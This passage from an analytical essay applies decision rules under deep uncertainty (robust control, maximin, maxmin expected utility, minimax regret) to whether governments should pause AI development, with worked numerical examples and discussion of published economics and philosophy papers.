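The same steps work for a planner who chooses how fast AI develops. Suppose catastrophe has a yearly probability h, the future is worth V if humanity survives, and extinction is worth 0. In Barnett and colleagues' formula for sudden events, the opponent multiplies the chance of an event by exp(loss/θ), so h becomes h × exp(V/θ). After adding back the penalty, the planner treats the danger as costing

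h × θ × (exp(V/θ) − 1)

a year, instead of h × V. If V is 100 and θ is 93, each percentage point of yearly danger costs 1.8 points of utility instead of 1. If θ is 40, it costs about 4.5.

The next table applies this to three paces of development. The gains and dangers are invented, and V is fixed at 100, whereas a full model would calculate V along with the best policy.

| Pace | Yearly gain | Yearly danger | Net gain, expected utility | Net gain, θ = 93 | Net gain, θ = 40 |
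|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 2.3 | 1% | **1.3** | 0.5 | −2.2 |
| Half speed | 1.5 | 0.5% | 1.0 | **0.6** | −0.7 |
| Pause | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The best choice is full speed for a planner who maximizes expected utility, half speed for one with moderate doubt about the model, and a pause for one with strong doubt. The danger doesn't have to be constant, as it is in Jones's simple model. The opponent can raise it more in some years than in others, and will raise it more when there is more to lose.

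Several governments may be choosing at once. In *An Integral Transformation Approach to Differential Games*, Boucekkine, Fabbri and colleagues (2025) study two groups of countries that each emit greenhouse gases and suffer from the total. Acting separately, the groups do worse than a global planner would, but fear that their model is wrong narrows the gap because caution insures them against bad climate outcomes. The same could happen in an AI race if each government mainly feared a shared catastrophe. A government that mainly feared falling behind a rival would instead plan for a worst case in which that was more likely, and might speed up.

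### Calibrating the penalty

Economists often choose θ by asking how easily they could tell the baseline from the distorted model using data. Hansen and Sargent use relative entropy and Chernoff entropy, which measures how fast the chance of picking the wrong model falls as data accumulate. If a statistician with decades of economic data would usually detect a distortion, the planner has little reason to fear it, and θ should be higher.

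For a catastrophe, we have no completed trials to use in the calculation, and if the first ends in extinction, nobody will be left to analyse it. Suppose fifty independent worlds each developed AI. An analyst who saw all fifty results, and who initially considered a 5 percent risk and a 14.7 percent risk equally likely, would still pick the wrong one about 11 percent of the time. After seeing only one world, the analyst would be wrong 45 percent of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. Data on smaller AI accidents could help, but only through a model that links them to catastrophe, and the planner distrusts that model.

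Barnett and colleagues treat the penalty as a matter of society's preferences and don't try to calibrate it. They report results for several values and examine the worst-case probabilities each one implies. For some of their results, they note, penalties of 0.1 and 0.05 are equivalent to relative risk aversion of 11 and 21. Those levels would be extreme if the odds were known, and are far above the values of 1 to 3 in Jones's calculations, so the case for such penalties must rest on distrust of the model. As with the coefficient of ambiguity aversion, an analyst can report the θ at which the decision changes. It helps to report the distorted probability too, since officials can judge a probability of 14.7 percent instead of 5 percent much more easily than a θ of 93.

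### Outcomes the baseline leaves out

The opponent can only reweight outcomes that have positive probability in the baseline. Multiplying zero by any number leaves it at zero, and relative entropy is infinite for a model that gives any probability to an outcome the baseline rules out. If the baseline puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a million, the planner will pause once θ falls to about 7.4. If the baseline puts it at exactly zero, continuing is worth 110 however low θ goes. A planner who uses this rule should therefore be very reluctant to rule anything out. Even that won't help with a disaster nobody has thought of, because the baseline doesn't include it.

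### When the exponential average is infinite

Fat tails cause the opposite problem. The formula averages exp(−V/θ), which grows exponentially with the size of the loss. If the probability of large losses falls only as a power of their size, that average is infinite for every finite θ. The option then looks infinitely bad even to a planner who trusts the baseline almost completely.

The earlier gamble with a Pareto index of 1.5 and γ = 2 is an example. Its expected utility is finite even without a floor on consumption, but with any finite penalty its value is minus infinity. A floor makes the value finite again but extremely sensitive to the floor's level.

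| Consumption floor | Expected utility | Value with θ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of today's level | −2.8 | −33 |
| 0.01% of today's level | −2.98 | About −9,860 |
| None | −3 | Minus infinity |

With a floor of 0.01 percent, the opponent concentrates almost all the probability on an outcome that has a one-in-a-million probability under the baseline. Hansen and Sargent list other measures of the distance between models, and a quadratic one would penalize such extreme reweighting more heavily. But it gives a finite value only if the losses have a finite variance, which requires a Pareto index above 2.

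As before, the problem comes from disasters that leave survivors, not from extinction. A planner who wants to include such disasters has to set a floor before choosing θ, because no value of θ can make up for a missing floor.

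## Choosing by the worst credible case

Smooth ambiguity aversion requires a weight for every forecast, and robust control requires a baseline model. A government that can justify neither the weights nor a baseline model can still compare its options by their worst cases, using either of two rules. Maximin compares the worst outcome of each option without using probabilities. Maxmin expected utility compares each option's expected utility under the credible prior that is least favourable to it.

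### Worst outcomes and worst priors

In 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald formalized the idea behind maximin by treating a decision as a game against an opponent, Nature, who sees the player's choice and then picks the worst possible state of the world. Watson and Holmes (2015), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, object that this is extremely pessimistic, because Nature can pick any possible state, however strong the evidence against it.

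In the running example, the worst outcome of continuing is extinction, worth 0, and the worst outcome of pausing is worth 100. Maximin therefore favours pausing, and would still do so if every forecaster put the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. But if extinction were also possible during a pause, for instance through nuclear war, both options would have a worst outcome of 0 and maximin would rank them equally.

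Maxmin expected utility is less extreme. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which a journal published in 1989, proposed scoring an option by

value = the minimum, over every prior P in the set C, of E_P[u],

where u is the utility of the option's outcome and E_P is the average under P. With only one prior in the set, this is ordinary expected utility.

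They began with a version of Ellsberg's puzzle that uses two urns, one with equal numbers of black and red balls and one with an unknown mix. People tend to prefer the first urn whichever colour they bet on. A set of priors explains this preference. If the share of black balls in the second urn could be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent, a bet on either colour has a worst-case chance of only 30 percent.

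The key axiom is uncertainty aversion, which holds that if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. Someone who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on has an even chance of winning from the second urn, whatever it contains, so the mixture removes the ambiguity. Under the usual independence axiom of expected utility, the mixture could be no better than either option. Gilboa and Schmeidler replaced that axiom with a weaker one, certainty-independence, under which mixing both options with the same sure thing never changes their ranking. They proved that a person chooses by the formula if and only if their preferences satisfy these two axioms and a few standard ones.

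Choosing by the worst credible case has a practical advantage over smooth ambiguity aversion. Adding 1,000 to every utility, or multiplying them all by ten, never changes the choice, so the analyst doesn't have to calibrate a coefficient or decide where to set zero on the utility scale. However, the theorem derives the set of priors from a person's choices, so it doesn't help a government decide which forecasts to admit.

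### The highest forecast decides

In the three-forecast example, continuing is worth 108.9, 104.5 or 88, so its score is the worst value, 88. Pausing wins with a score of 100. The choice depends only on whether the highest forecast exceeds the breakeven of 9.1 percent, so the 1 and 5 percent forecasts have no influence.

Under this rule, the value of spending on safety also depends only on how much it improves the worst case. A safeguard that cuts the 20 percent forecast to 16 percent is worth up to 4.4 points, three times its value under expected utility. One that cuts the 5 percent forecast to 1 percent is worth nothing, because it leaves the worst case unchanged.

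A rule named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz also counts the best case. The government puts a weight w on the least favourable prior and the rest on the most favourable one. In the example, continuing is then worth 88w + 108.9(1 − w), which falls below 100 once w passes about 43 percent. At a weight of 50 percent it is worth 98.5.

| Lowest and highest forecasts | Maxmin value of continuing (pausing = 100) | Weight on the worst forecast above which pausing wins |
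|---|---|---|
| 1% and 8% | 101.2 | Never |
| 1% and 10% | 99 | 90% |
| 1% and 20% | 88 | 43% |
| 1% and 50% | 55 | 17% |
| 0.01% and 95% | 5.5 | 10% |

The last row uses roughly the full range of estimates that Growiec and Prettner collected. With a range that wide, even a fairly optimistic government would pause. Changing the highest forecast also moves the threshold far more than changing the lowest. If the lowest forecast in the third row fell from 1 percent to zero, the threshold would rise only from 43 to 45 percent.

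The weight expresses how cautious the government wants to be when it can't choose between forecasts, so no evidence about AI can show what the weight should be. If the government applied the weight, w, to outcomes instead of forecasts, w would be a probability of catastrophe. Continuing would then be worth 110(1 − w), and pausing would be better once w passed 9.1 percent.

### When is maximin reasonable?

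The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known defence of maximin in *A Theory of Justice*, where people choose principles for their society without knowing what position they will hold in it. Rawls did not recommend the rule for decisions in general. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, sets out the three conditions under which Rawls thought it made sense:

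- The person choosing has no reliable probabilities.
- They care very little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

Rawls thought the case for maximin was strongest when a situation met all three conditions to a high degree.

In 2006 Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, turned these conditions into a version of the precautionary principle. Suppose option A gives you either $100 or a bullet, and option B either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, B is clearly the sensible choice. Gardiner argued that climate change was similar, because nobody had reliable probabilities for its costs, those costs might be catastrophic, and the world economy could afford to stabilise emissions. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that no single principle captures what people mean by precaution,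 and that a collection of practices from navigation fits their intuitions better. Even so, the conditions are a useful test of whether maximin suits a particular problem.

Extinction is plainly an outcome that people could hardly accept. Permanent loss of human control probably is too.

AI only partly meets the condition about probabilities. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right to reject forecasts of extinction as unreliable, their argument strengthens the case for maximin, although they did not want that conclusion. But if the forecasts contain some information, maxmin expected utility is the better rule, because maximin would ignore that information.

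The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. On Jones's figures for γ = 2, the loss from giving up faster growth alone is only about five points, which a rich society might regard as a small sacrifice. But if AI also halves mortality, the loss is about 41 points, and few people would consider doubling their life expectancy unimportant. The poor also stand to gain much more from extra consumption than the average American in Jones's model. A short pause meets this condition better than a permanent ban, provided the gains are still available afterwards and the pause itself is safe.

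### The case for maximin in AI regulation

Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of AI*, argue that maximin suits AI well. They don't think a catastrophe is likely, and consider extinction less likely still. But they argue that the benefits and harms of AI are both uncertain, so a regulator can't wait for a normal cost–benefit analysis. When one of the possible harms is catastrophic, they recommend the policy with the best worst-case outcome. Tokson applied this reasoning to California's SB 1047, which would have imposed basic safety requirements on frontier model developers, and called the bill a small step in the right direction.

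Arbel and colleagues offer several replies to the objection that caution would deprive humanity of enormous benefits. Some benefits of AI come with harms, such as growth that puts people out of work, and regulation need not mean a ban. Human life is already extremely valuable, and people will go on inventing things without highly capable AI. If an asteroid or a lethal pandemic threatened humanity, governments could relax the rules. Finally, Arbel and colleagues see a moral duty to err on the side of caution, because extinction would make many of earlier generations' sacrifices pointless, whereas later generations could still decide to speed up AI development.

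The last of these is the strongest, because the loss would be irreversible while the gain can probably wait. The reply that regulation need not mean a ban is weaker, because maximin may well require one. Suppose mandatory safety tests would halve all three forecasts, to 0.5, 2.5 and 10 percent, but lower utility by one point. With equal weights, continuing with tests would have an expected utility of 104.2, so a follower of Savage would choose it. But under the worst forecast its expected utility is only 98, so maxmin expected utility still favours pausing. The tests would have to bring the highest forecast below about 8.2 percent for that rule to favour them over a pause. Plain maximin would rule them out however well they worked, unless they made extinction impossible. An argument from maximin therefore supports something much stricter than the moderate regulation that Arbel and colleagues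 want.

### Sunstein's objections

Arbel and colleagues draw on Sunstein's earlier article, *Maximin* (2020), but he is much more guarded about the rule than they are. He called it "a terrible idea" for regulation in general because it is likely to make people worse off, but allowed that it can be attractive when tails are fat or probabilities are unknown. The 2024 article considers four objections to using the rule under Knightian uncertainty and ranks them from weakest to strongest.

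The weakest objection is that the argument for maximin is trivial, because a government needs no special rule to justify removing a possible catastrophe at almost no cost. But real precautions are expensive. Sunstein thinks that following maximin on climate change would mean much higher energy prices and more poverty, and that removing the worst cases of AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and income.

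A defender can reply by relaxing the condition about gains and comparing how far apart the options' worst outcomes are with how far apart their best outcomes are. Sunstein imagines one option with outcomes between −5 and 10 and another with outcomes between −6 and 15. Maximin picks the first, which is sensible only if the difference between −5 and −6 matters a great deal, for instance if it means life or death. In the running example, the worst outcomes of continuing and pausing differ by 100 points and the best by only 10, which favours caution. If safe AI were worth 300 instead of 110, the best outcomes would differ by 200 points, which would favour continuing.

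A more technical objection, which economists raised against Rawls, is that only someone with infinite risk aversion would choose by maximin. Such a person would turn down a 99.9999 percent chance of a wonderful life to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible one, even if the alternative was almost certain to be very bad. Sunstein answers that this example uses known probabilities, while maximin is defended for cases where none are known. But he concedes that the objection can succeed when the probability lies within a known range. If the chance of disaster is between 0.02 and 0.05 percent, plain maximin still requires a regulator to eliminate it at any price. Maxmin expected utility avoids this problem by using the worst probability in the range. At 0.05 percent, continuing is worth 109.9 in the running example, so the government should continue.

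A deeper objection, which Milton Friedman took from Savage, is that Knightian uncertainty doesn't exist, because people's choices always imply probabilities. Sunstein agrees that they do, but points out that the choices of his two Labradors imply probabilities too. The philosopher Jon Elster observed that a political scientist could be made to state the chance that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would act on the answer. These examples show that a probability can lack good grounds, but not what a government should do instead of relying on it. A follower of Savage can still argue that acting on a poorly grounded average is better than ignoring it.

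Sunstein gives most weight to the objection that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often say at least that a risk is, for example, between 1 and 5 percent, which Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty. Breakeven analysis may then be enough. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it, even without knowing which figure is more likely. If a technology costs society $500 million and brings benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion, a ban would be a mistake.

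Bounded uncertainty makes maximin unnecessary in many cases, but not in the running example. The three forecasts there fall on both sides of 9.1 percent, so breakeven analysis can't settle the choice and the government still needs another rule.

Maximin also has the budget problem that Pindyck raised about fat tails. Sunstein notes that eliminating even one possible catastrophe might use up the money needed to address lesser dangers that are 90 percent likely. He still concludes that strong protective measures against a possible AI catastrophe can be reasonable when waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He thinks maximin makes most sense when the worst case is much worse under one option than the other, the possible gains are not hugely different, and precaution doesn't impose extremely large losses.

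### How plausible must the worst case be?

A defender can shorten the list of catastrophes by requiring each one to be plausible. Gardiner restricts the precautionary principle to credible threats, so that nobody can block a technology by inventing a disaster. This restriction helps plain maximin most, because without it any imaginable disaster counts in full. But when nobody has reliable probabilities, the threshold for plausibility can't be a number such as 1 percent. People then have to judge plausibility by the quality of the arguments, and a threat can go from irrelevant to decisive by barely crossing the threshold.

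Letting plausibility vary by degrees would be more natural. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) give each possible state of the world a number from 0 to 1 for how firmly it belongs on the list of possibilities. Unlike probabilities, these numbers need not add up to 1. A planner can also include a residual state for whatever nobody has thought of, by setting limits on how much better one option might do than another in that state.

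This gives the precautionary principle a precise form. Suppose each of the three forecasts has full membership, and the government multiplies each option's value under each forecast by that forecast's membership, then adds up the results. Continuing leads by 1.4 points. If the residual state has a membership of 0.1, pausing overtakes continuing as long as any surprise would leave pausing more than 14 points ahead. The result depends on that assumption about surprises, which is very hard to check.

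Applying the same weights to maximin produces absurd results. Dominitz and Manski multiply each option's welfare in a state by the state's membership and choose the option with the highest minimum. With full membership for all three forecasts, pausing wins because its minimum is 100, compared with 88 for continuing. Now suppose the government loses confidence in the most optimistic forecast and halves its membership. Under that forecast, continuing falls from 108.9 to 54.5 and pausing from 100 to 50. These are now each option's lowest score, so continuing wins, and the government has become more willing to take the risk because it trusts the optimistic forecast less.

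The problem arises because a lower weight makes a good outcome look bad. Dominitz and Manski found that this problem disappears if the planner instead weights regret, which is the gap between an option's outcome in a given state and the best outcome any option could have achieved in that state.

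## Comparing pausing and continuing by their largest regret

Savage, whose axioms underpin expected utility, also proposed a rule that needs no probabilities. In a 1951 review of Wald's work, Savage criticised maximin for considering only the worst states of the world and suggested comparing options by regret instead, as Dominitz and Manski (2025) recount in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. (Despite its title, that paper doesn't discuss whether to pause AI. It asks whether AI will become better than people at drawing conclusions from incomplete data, and doubts that current methods will get there.)

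Let w(c, s) be the utility of option c in state s. The regret of c in that state is

regret(c, s) = max w(d, s) − w(c, s),

where the maximum is over every available option d. An option that turns out to be the best has a regret of zero. Minimax regret finds the largest regret that each option could have in any state, and chooses the option for which that number is smallest.

### Two possible mistakes

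In the three-forecast example, each forecast is a state, and an option's utility in that state is its expected utility under the forecast.

| Forecast that is right | Regret of continuing | Regret of pausing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 8.9 |
| 5% | 0 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 12 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 12 | 8.9 |

Pausing is the better choice by this measure, because its largest regret is 8.9 points, compared with 12 for continuing. The 5 percent forecast doesn't affect this comparison.

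Dominitz and Manski illustrate a shortcut for choosing between two options with a doctor who must either watch a patient or treat an illness that the patient may not have. If treatment works equally well whether or not the patient is ill, the doctor should take the midpoint of the lowest and highest credible probabilities of illness and treat if that midpoint is above the breakeven probability. For AI, the midpoint of 1 and 20 percent is 10.5 percent, which is above the 9.1 percent breakeven, so the government should pause.

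If the highest forecast fell from 20 to 15 percent, maxmin expected utility would still favour pausing. But the midpoint of the range would be 8 percent, and minimax regret would favour continuing, because its largest regret would be 6.5, compared with 8.9 for pausing.

The rule also works without forecasts, with catastrophe and no catastrophe as the only states. Continuing has a regret of 100 if catastrophe happens, and pausing has a regret of 10 if it doesn't, so the government should pause under minimax regret, as it should under maximin. If safe AI were worth 300, pausing would have a regret of 200, and the government should then continue under minimax regret but still pause under maximin. Disasters that strike whatever the government does add no regret to any option, so they don't prevent a choice under minimax regret as they do under maximin.

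### Developing AI part of the way

A government might not have to choose one option outright. The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, considers a planner who can give one treatment to part of a population and another to the rest. Treatment A is worth between L_A and U_A, treatment B is worth between L_B and U_B, and either could be better. Minimax regret then assigns B to the share

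(U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)].

The share for B is the largest regret from giving everyone A, divided by the sum of that regret and the largest regret from giving everyone B. If A is pausing, worth 100 for certain, and B is continuing, worth between 88 and 108.9, the largest regrets are 8.9 for pausing and 12 for continuing. The share for continuing is therefore 8.9/20.9, or about 43 percent.

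Suppose the government allows 43 percent of full development, and this brings 43 percent of the gain or loss from continuing. If the 1 percent forecast is right, the government misses 57 percent of the 8.9 points it could have gained. If the 20 percent forecast is right, it loses 43 percent of the 12 points it would have lost by continuing fully. Its largest regret is therefore about 5.1 points, well below the 8.9 for a full pause. Manski compares this approach to not putting all one's eggs in one basket. Under maxmin expected utility, the government would still choose a full pause.

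But a failed treatment harms only the patients who received it, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill everybody. So it is not obvious what 43 percent of development would mean.

The government could draw lots, with a 43 percent chance of continuing. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) shows that minimax regret favours this kind of randomisation when nobody knows whether a policy helps or harms. The regret of 5.1 is an average over the possible draws, though. Once the government has drawn, its regret could be as high as 8.9 if it pauses or 12 if it continues. Voters also seem unlikely to accept a lottery over extinction. If lotteries are ruled out, the same paper's rule is to adopt a policy only if the sum of its best and worst possible effects is positive. For continuing, the sum is 8.9 − 12 = −3.1, so the government should pause.

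A more realistic form of partial development is to limit how capable AI systems may become. If catastrophe is possible only once development passes some threshold, how well the limit works depends on where that threshold is.

- If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between a pause and full development, the danger grows in proportion to development. The best share is then 45 percent, with a largest regret of 4.9, which is close to Manski's answer.
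- If the first step beyond a pause brings the full danger, 43 percent of development gives up most of the gains and avoids none of the risk. Its largest regret is 16.6, which is worse than either pausing or continuing.
- If the danger begins somewhere above 43 percent, stopping at 43 percent is safe and its largest regret is 4.6.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and that researchers cannot reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. It therefore recommends conservative limits. Minimax regret supports that advice if the location of the threshold is completely unknown. The largest regret is 8.9 for pausing, 16.6 for 43 percent development and 16.3 for full development, so the rule selects pausing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which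 models a moratorium, omits partial development and lets governments only pause or race, on the grounds that this is how they actually decide.

Pauses can also differ in length, and risk need not fall in proportion to that length. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) estimates the probability of catastrophe for pauses that every side respects. The estimates depend on how long AI takeoff, the period of very rapid progress, would last at full speed.

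| | Takeoff lasts 18 months | Takeoff lasts 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 80% | 87% |
| 24-month pause | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| 36-month pause | 2.3% | 10.3% |

The first two years of a pause remove most of the risk. If safe AI follows the pause and is worth 110, as before, a third year is worth 4.8 points if takeoff is fast and 17.4 if it is slow. Under minimax regret, the longer pause is better unless a year's delay loses more than 11.1 points, the midpoint of those two values. In the running example, even giving up AI forever loses only 10. But the probabilities behind these figures come from a single model, and its risk from racing is at least four times the highest of the three forecasts.

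### An option nobody would choose

Now suppose an adviser adds a crash programme to the government's options. It is worth 130 if the 1 percent forecast is right, about 111 if the 5 percent one is, and 40 if the 20 percent one is.

| Forecast that is right | Regret of continuing | Regret of pausing | Regret of the crash programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.1 | 30 | 0 |
| 5% | 6.6 | 11.1 | 0 |
| 20% | 12 | 0 | 60 |
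| Largest regret | 21.1 | 30 | 60 |

The crash programme has by far the largest regret, so the government rejects it. But the rule now ranks continuing above pausing, although neither option has changed. Any programme worth more than 112 under the 1 percent forecast would reverse the order, however badly it did under the 20 percent forecast.

This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option should not reverse the ranking of the existing ones. Expected utility, smooth ambiguity aversion, multiplier preferences and maxmin expected utility all satisfy it, because they score each option independently of the others.

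Dominitz and Manski are not very worried by violations of this kind. They want decision theory to help people do well in the choice they face, and don't regard consistency across hypothetical choices as a virtue in itself. A government has only one list of options, so it may not matter what it would have done with another. One can also argue that the reversal makes sense because a government that pauses gives up more if a crash programme is possible, but this defence is weak here, since the 30 points were available only to a government willing to risk losing 60.

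The bigger problem is that governments don't receive a fixed list of options. A company that wanted to continue could propose a reckless programme it expected the government to reject, because adding that option can change the choice from pausing to continuing. Comparing options two at a time would prevent this in the example, because pausing beats both continuing and the crash programme. With other numbers, though, A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A. It seems safer to settle the list before calculating any regrets, and then to check whether the choice stays the same when the rejected options are removed. Officials should know that in this example it changes.

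### Manski's case for the rule

Manski likes regret because it counts both kinds of mistake and weights each by the harm it does. A conventional statistical test limits the chance of only one kind of mistake, usually to 5 percent, and does not account for how much harm either would do. When a decision depends on a test, regret is the probability that the test leads to the wrong choice multiplied by the resulting loss.

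Suppose a government uses a safety test to decide whether to continue or pause. If the true risk is 20 percent, the test wrongly clears AI 30 percent of the time, for an expected regret of 0.3 × 12 = 3.6. If the true risk is 1 percent, the test raises a false alarm 40 percent of the time, for an expected regret of 0.4 × 8.9 ≈ 3.6. Under minimax regret, the two error rates are balanced because they produce about the same expected regret. A regulator who insisted on a false alarm rate of 5 percent would probably have to accept many more missed dangers.

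*Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) reports that most theoretical work on policy choice since 2004 has used a minimax approach, usually with regret. It suggests thinking of the largest regret as the most compensation a policymaker might have to pay for a wrong decision. That works for a mistaken pause, since a government could at least try to compensate people who missed out on the benefits of AI, but it doesn't work for extinction, which would leave nobody to compensate.

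Weighting regret by degree of membership also avoids the absurd results that Dominitz and Manski found with maximin. If the membership of the 20 percent forecast falls below 0.74, continuing becomes the better choice, as one would expect. The method can also include surprises. Suppose the highest forecast is 15 percent, so continuing is the better choice before surprises are considered, and the residual state has a membership of 0.1. Pausing becomes the better choice if a surprise could make its outcome at least 89 points better than that of continuing. A surprise that caused extinction only under continuing would be enough, because the gap would be 100 points.

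Manski calls minimax regret reasonable rather than optimal. He thinks no rule can be called optimal when each option is better in some state. One reason to hesitate about using the rule is that it treats a point of lost benefit the same as a point of harm. Someone who thinks it is worse for a government to cause deaths than to fail to prevent them would have to build that into the utilities before applying the rule.

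### A hundred climate models

In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) applied minimax regret to a much larger set of models. They combined five projections of population and economic growth, two climate models, two versions of the cost of cutting emissions and five damage functions to get 100 possible worlds. For each world, they calculated the emissions path that would maximise expected welfare in that world. They then tested each path in all 100 worlds and picked the one with the smallest maximum regret.

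That path brings carbon dioxide emissions to zero by 2050. Its peak warming averages 2.2°C across the 100 worlds and never exceeds 2.6°C, whereas some other combinations of path and world reach 5°C. When Rennels and colleagues instead maximised average welfare, weighting every world equally, emissions reached zero nearly thirty years later.

Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused, on average, four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little, and the largest regret was about fifteen times as high. The worst cases were scenarios in which warming permanently slows economic growth, so that the damage builds up each year, especially if emissions would otherwise be high.

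This may be partly due to the choice of models. The five damage functions differ greatly, while the two cost functions for cutting emissions come from the same model and differ mainly in when it becomes possible to remove more carbon than people emit. Rennels and colleagues acknowledge that few suitable cost functions were available. If they had included worlds in which rapid cuts were extremely expensive, cutting too fast would have caused more regret.

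The thirty-year gap is also weaker evidence of the decision rule's effect than it seems. A path's average regret is the average welfare of the best path in each world minus the path's own average welfare. The first term doesn't depend on the planner's choice, so the path with the lowest average regret also has the highest average welfare. Among the 100 candidates, that path reaches zero emissions in 2050 too. The calculation that gave the later date allowed any feasible path, while the regret calculation was limited to the 100. Isolating the rule's effect would require using the same set of paths in both calculations.

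The study also assumes that governments choose a path once and never learn anything, and it leaves out most climate tipping points.

### Are the regrets from AI lopsided too?

In the three-forecast example, the regret of making the wrong choice grows by 1.1 points for each percentage point between the true risk and the 9.1 percent breakeven. Because the breakeven is much closer to 0 than to 100 percent, the regret of pausing can't exceed 10, even if AI is perfectly safe, while the regret of continuing could be as high as 100. Minimax regret therefore favours pausing if any credible forecast is above 18.2 percent, however low the other forecasts are. With the range from 0.01 to 95 percent that Growiec and Prettner collected, the largest regret is 94.5 for continuing and 10 for pausing.

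Larger benefits can reverse this. If AI halves mortality, which makes a safe AI future worth about 141 at γ = 2, continuing is better under all three forecasts and so has no regret. Even with forecasts from 1 to 50 percent, its largest regret is about 29.5, compared with 39.6 for pausing. In the earlier case where safe AI had a 1 percent chance of being worth 10,000 and a pause gave up that chance forever, minimax regret would favour continuing even with forecasts from 0.01 to 95 percent. The climate study has no comparable loss from too much caution, because cutting emissions too quickly doesn't deprive people of the chance to live twice as long.

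No published study appears to have calculated regrets for an AI pause. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They consider a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares advocate in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the paper, wrongly refusing the treaty could lead to extinction, while a country that wrongly signed it could lose economic, military, scientific and medical benefits and fall behind countries that didn't sign. The paper doesn't quantify these consequences.

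Barrett and colleagues note that a country could leave the treaty or join it later, so either decision might be reversible. But joining later is useless after a catastrophe, while many of AI's benefits would still be available after a pause. The regret from a mistaken pause of a few years is therefore closer to the loss from the delay than to the full value of AI, which again favours caution. Some losses from delay are permanent, though, such as the deaths of people whom AI would have saved, and the regret could be much larger if the pause were itself dangerous.

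## Allowing for the worst cases of delay

So far a pause has been worth exactly 100 whatever happens. This favours caution, because the pessimistic forecasts lower the value of continuing but not of pausing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) rejects the idea of a safe baseline and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. If he is right, a government has to consider the worst cases of delay as well as those of development.

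### What a pause may prolong or create

**Other catastrophes.** Pausing AI could leave the world exposed for longer to catastrophes with other causes, such as nuclear war or a pandemic, which advanced AI might help to prevent or contain. The available estimates of these dangers are low. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* for a chance of about 1 in 1,000 per century that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe. The paper estimates that a one-year delay would reduce the risk from AI by about one percentage point and increase the risk from nature by 0.0001 points. It finds that delay still reduces total risk after adding nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, but it leaves out engineered pandemics. Bostrom also expects the background danger to rise if AI systems just short of full capability spread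 bioweapons or raise the stakes enough to start a major war.

**A less careful rival.** Bostrom warns that a pause could drive development underground, or towards less scrupulous companies and less cooperative states. An exemption for national security could push development into military programmes. He thinks the leading developers are only months apart. How much that gap matters depends on how AI progresses, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. If progress is steady, a lab that starts a year behind stays about a year behind, but the first lab whose AI can rapidly improve itself might gain many years' worth of progress on its competitors. Ord still thinks that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because the danger will be easier to see as systems get closer to that level. The argument also requires that a rival would be less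 careful, and none of this shows that.

A brief pause may become a permanent ban. Bostrom suggests that people might postpone the launch each time its date arrives, and that those in charge might always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting. Better chips and algorithms could also accumulate during the pause, causing a dangerous jump in AI capabilities when it ends. Bostrom presents these as plausible ways for a pause to backfire and doesn't estimate their probabilities.

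About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. That number is well established, but how many of those deaths AI could prevent is speculative. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would reduce everyone's mortality to that of a healthy 20-year-old, raising average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. Launching it immediately would then lengthen people's lives on average unless the risk of extinction exceeded 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life expectancy, the cutoff would be 33 percent.

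In the running example, avoidable deaths belong in the value of a safe AI future. Jones's model already counts them there, which is why halving mortality raised that value to about 141. Also adding them to the probability of catastrophe during a pause would count them twice.

### Adding a danger to the pause

Suppose a paused world has a probability q of extinction, and continuing would remove this danger completely. Pausing is then worth 100 × (1 − q). Experts disagree about q, and their credible estimates range from zero to some maximum.

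Under maxmin expected utility, continuing still scores 88, its value under the 20 percent forecast. Pausing now scores its value at the highest credible q, which falls below 88 once that q exceeds 12 percent, so the rule then favors continuing. Minimax regret switches to continuing at a much lower q. The largest regret from continuing is 12, which occurs if the 20 percent forecast is right and the pause would have been safe. The largest regret from pausing occurs if the 1 percent forecast is right and q is at its highest. It equals 8.9 points plus one point for every percentage point of q, so it exceeds 12 when the highest credible q is above about 3.1 percent.

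The two thresholds differ because minimax regret already counts the benefits that a pause gives up. Pausing starts only 3.1 points ahead under minimax regret, compared with 12 points under maxmin. If everyone agreed on the exact value of q, a q of about 1.6 percent would be enough to reverse the choice under minimax regret, because a perfectly safe pause would no longer be possible.

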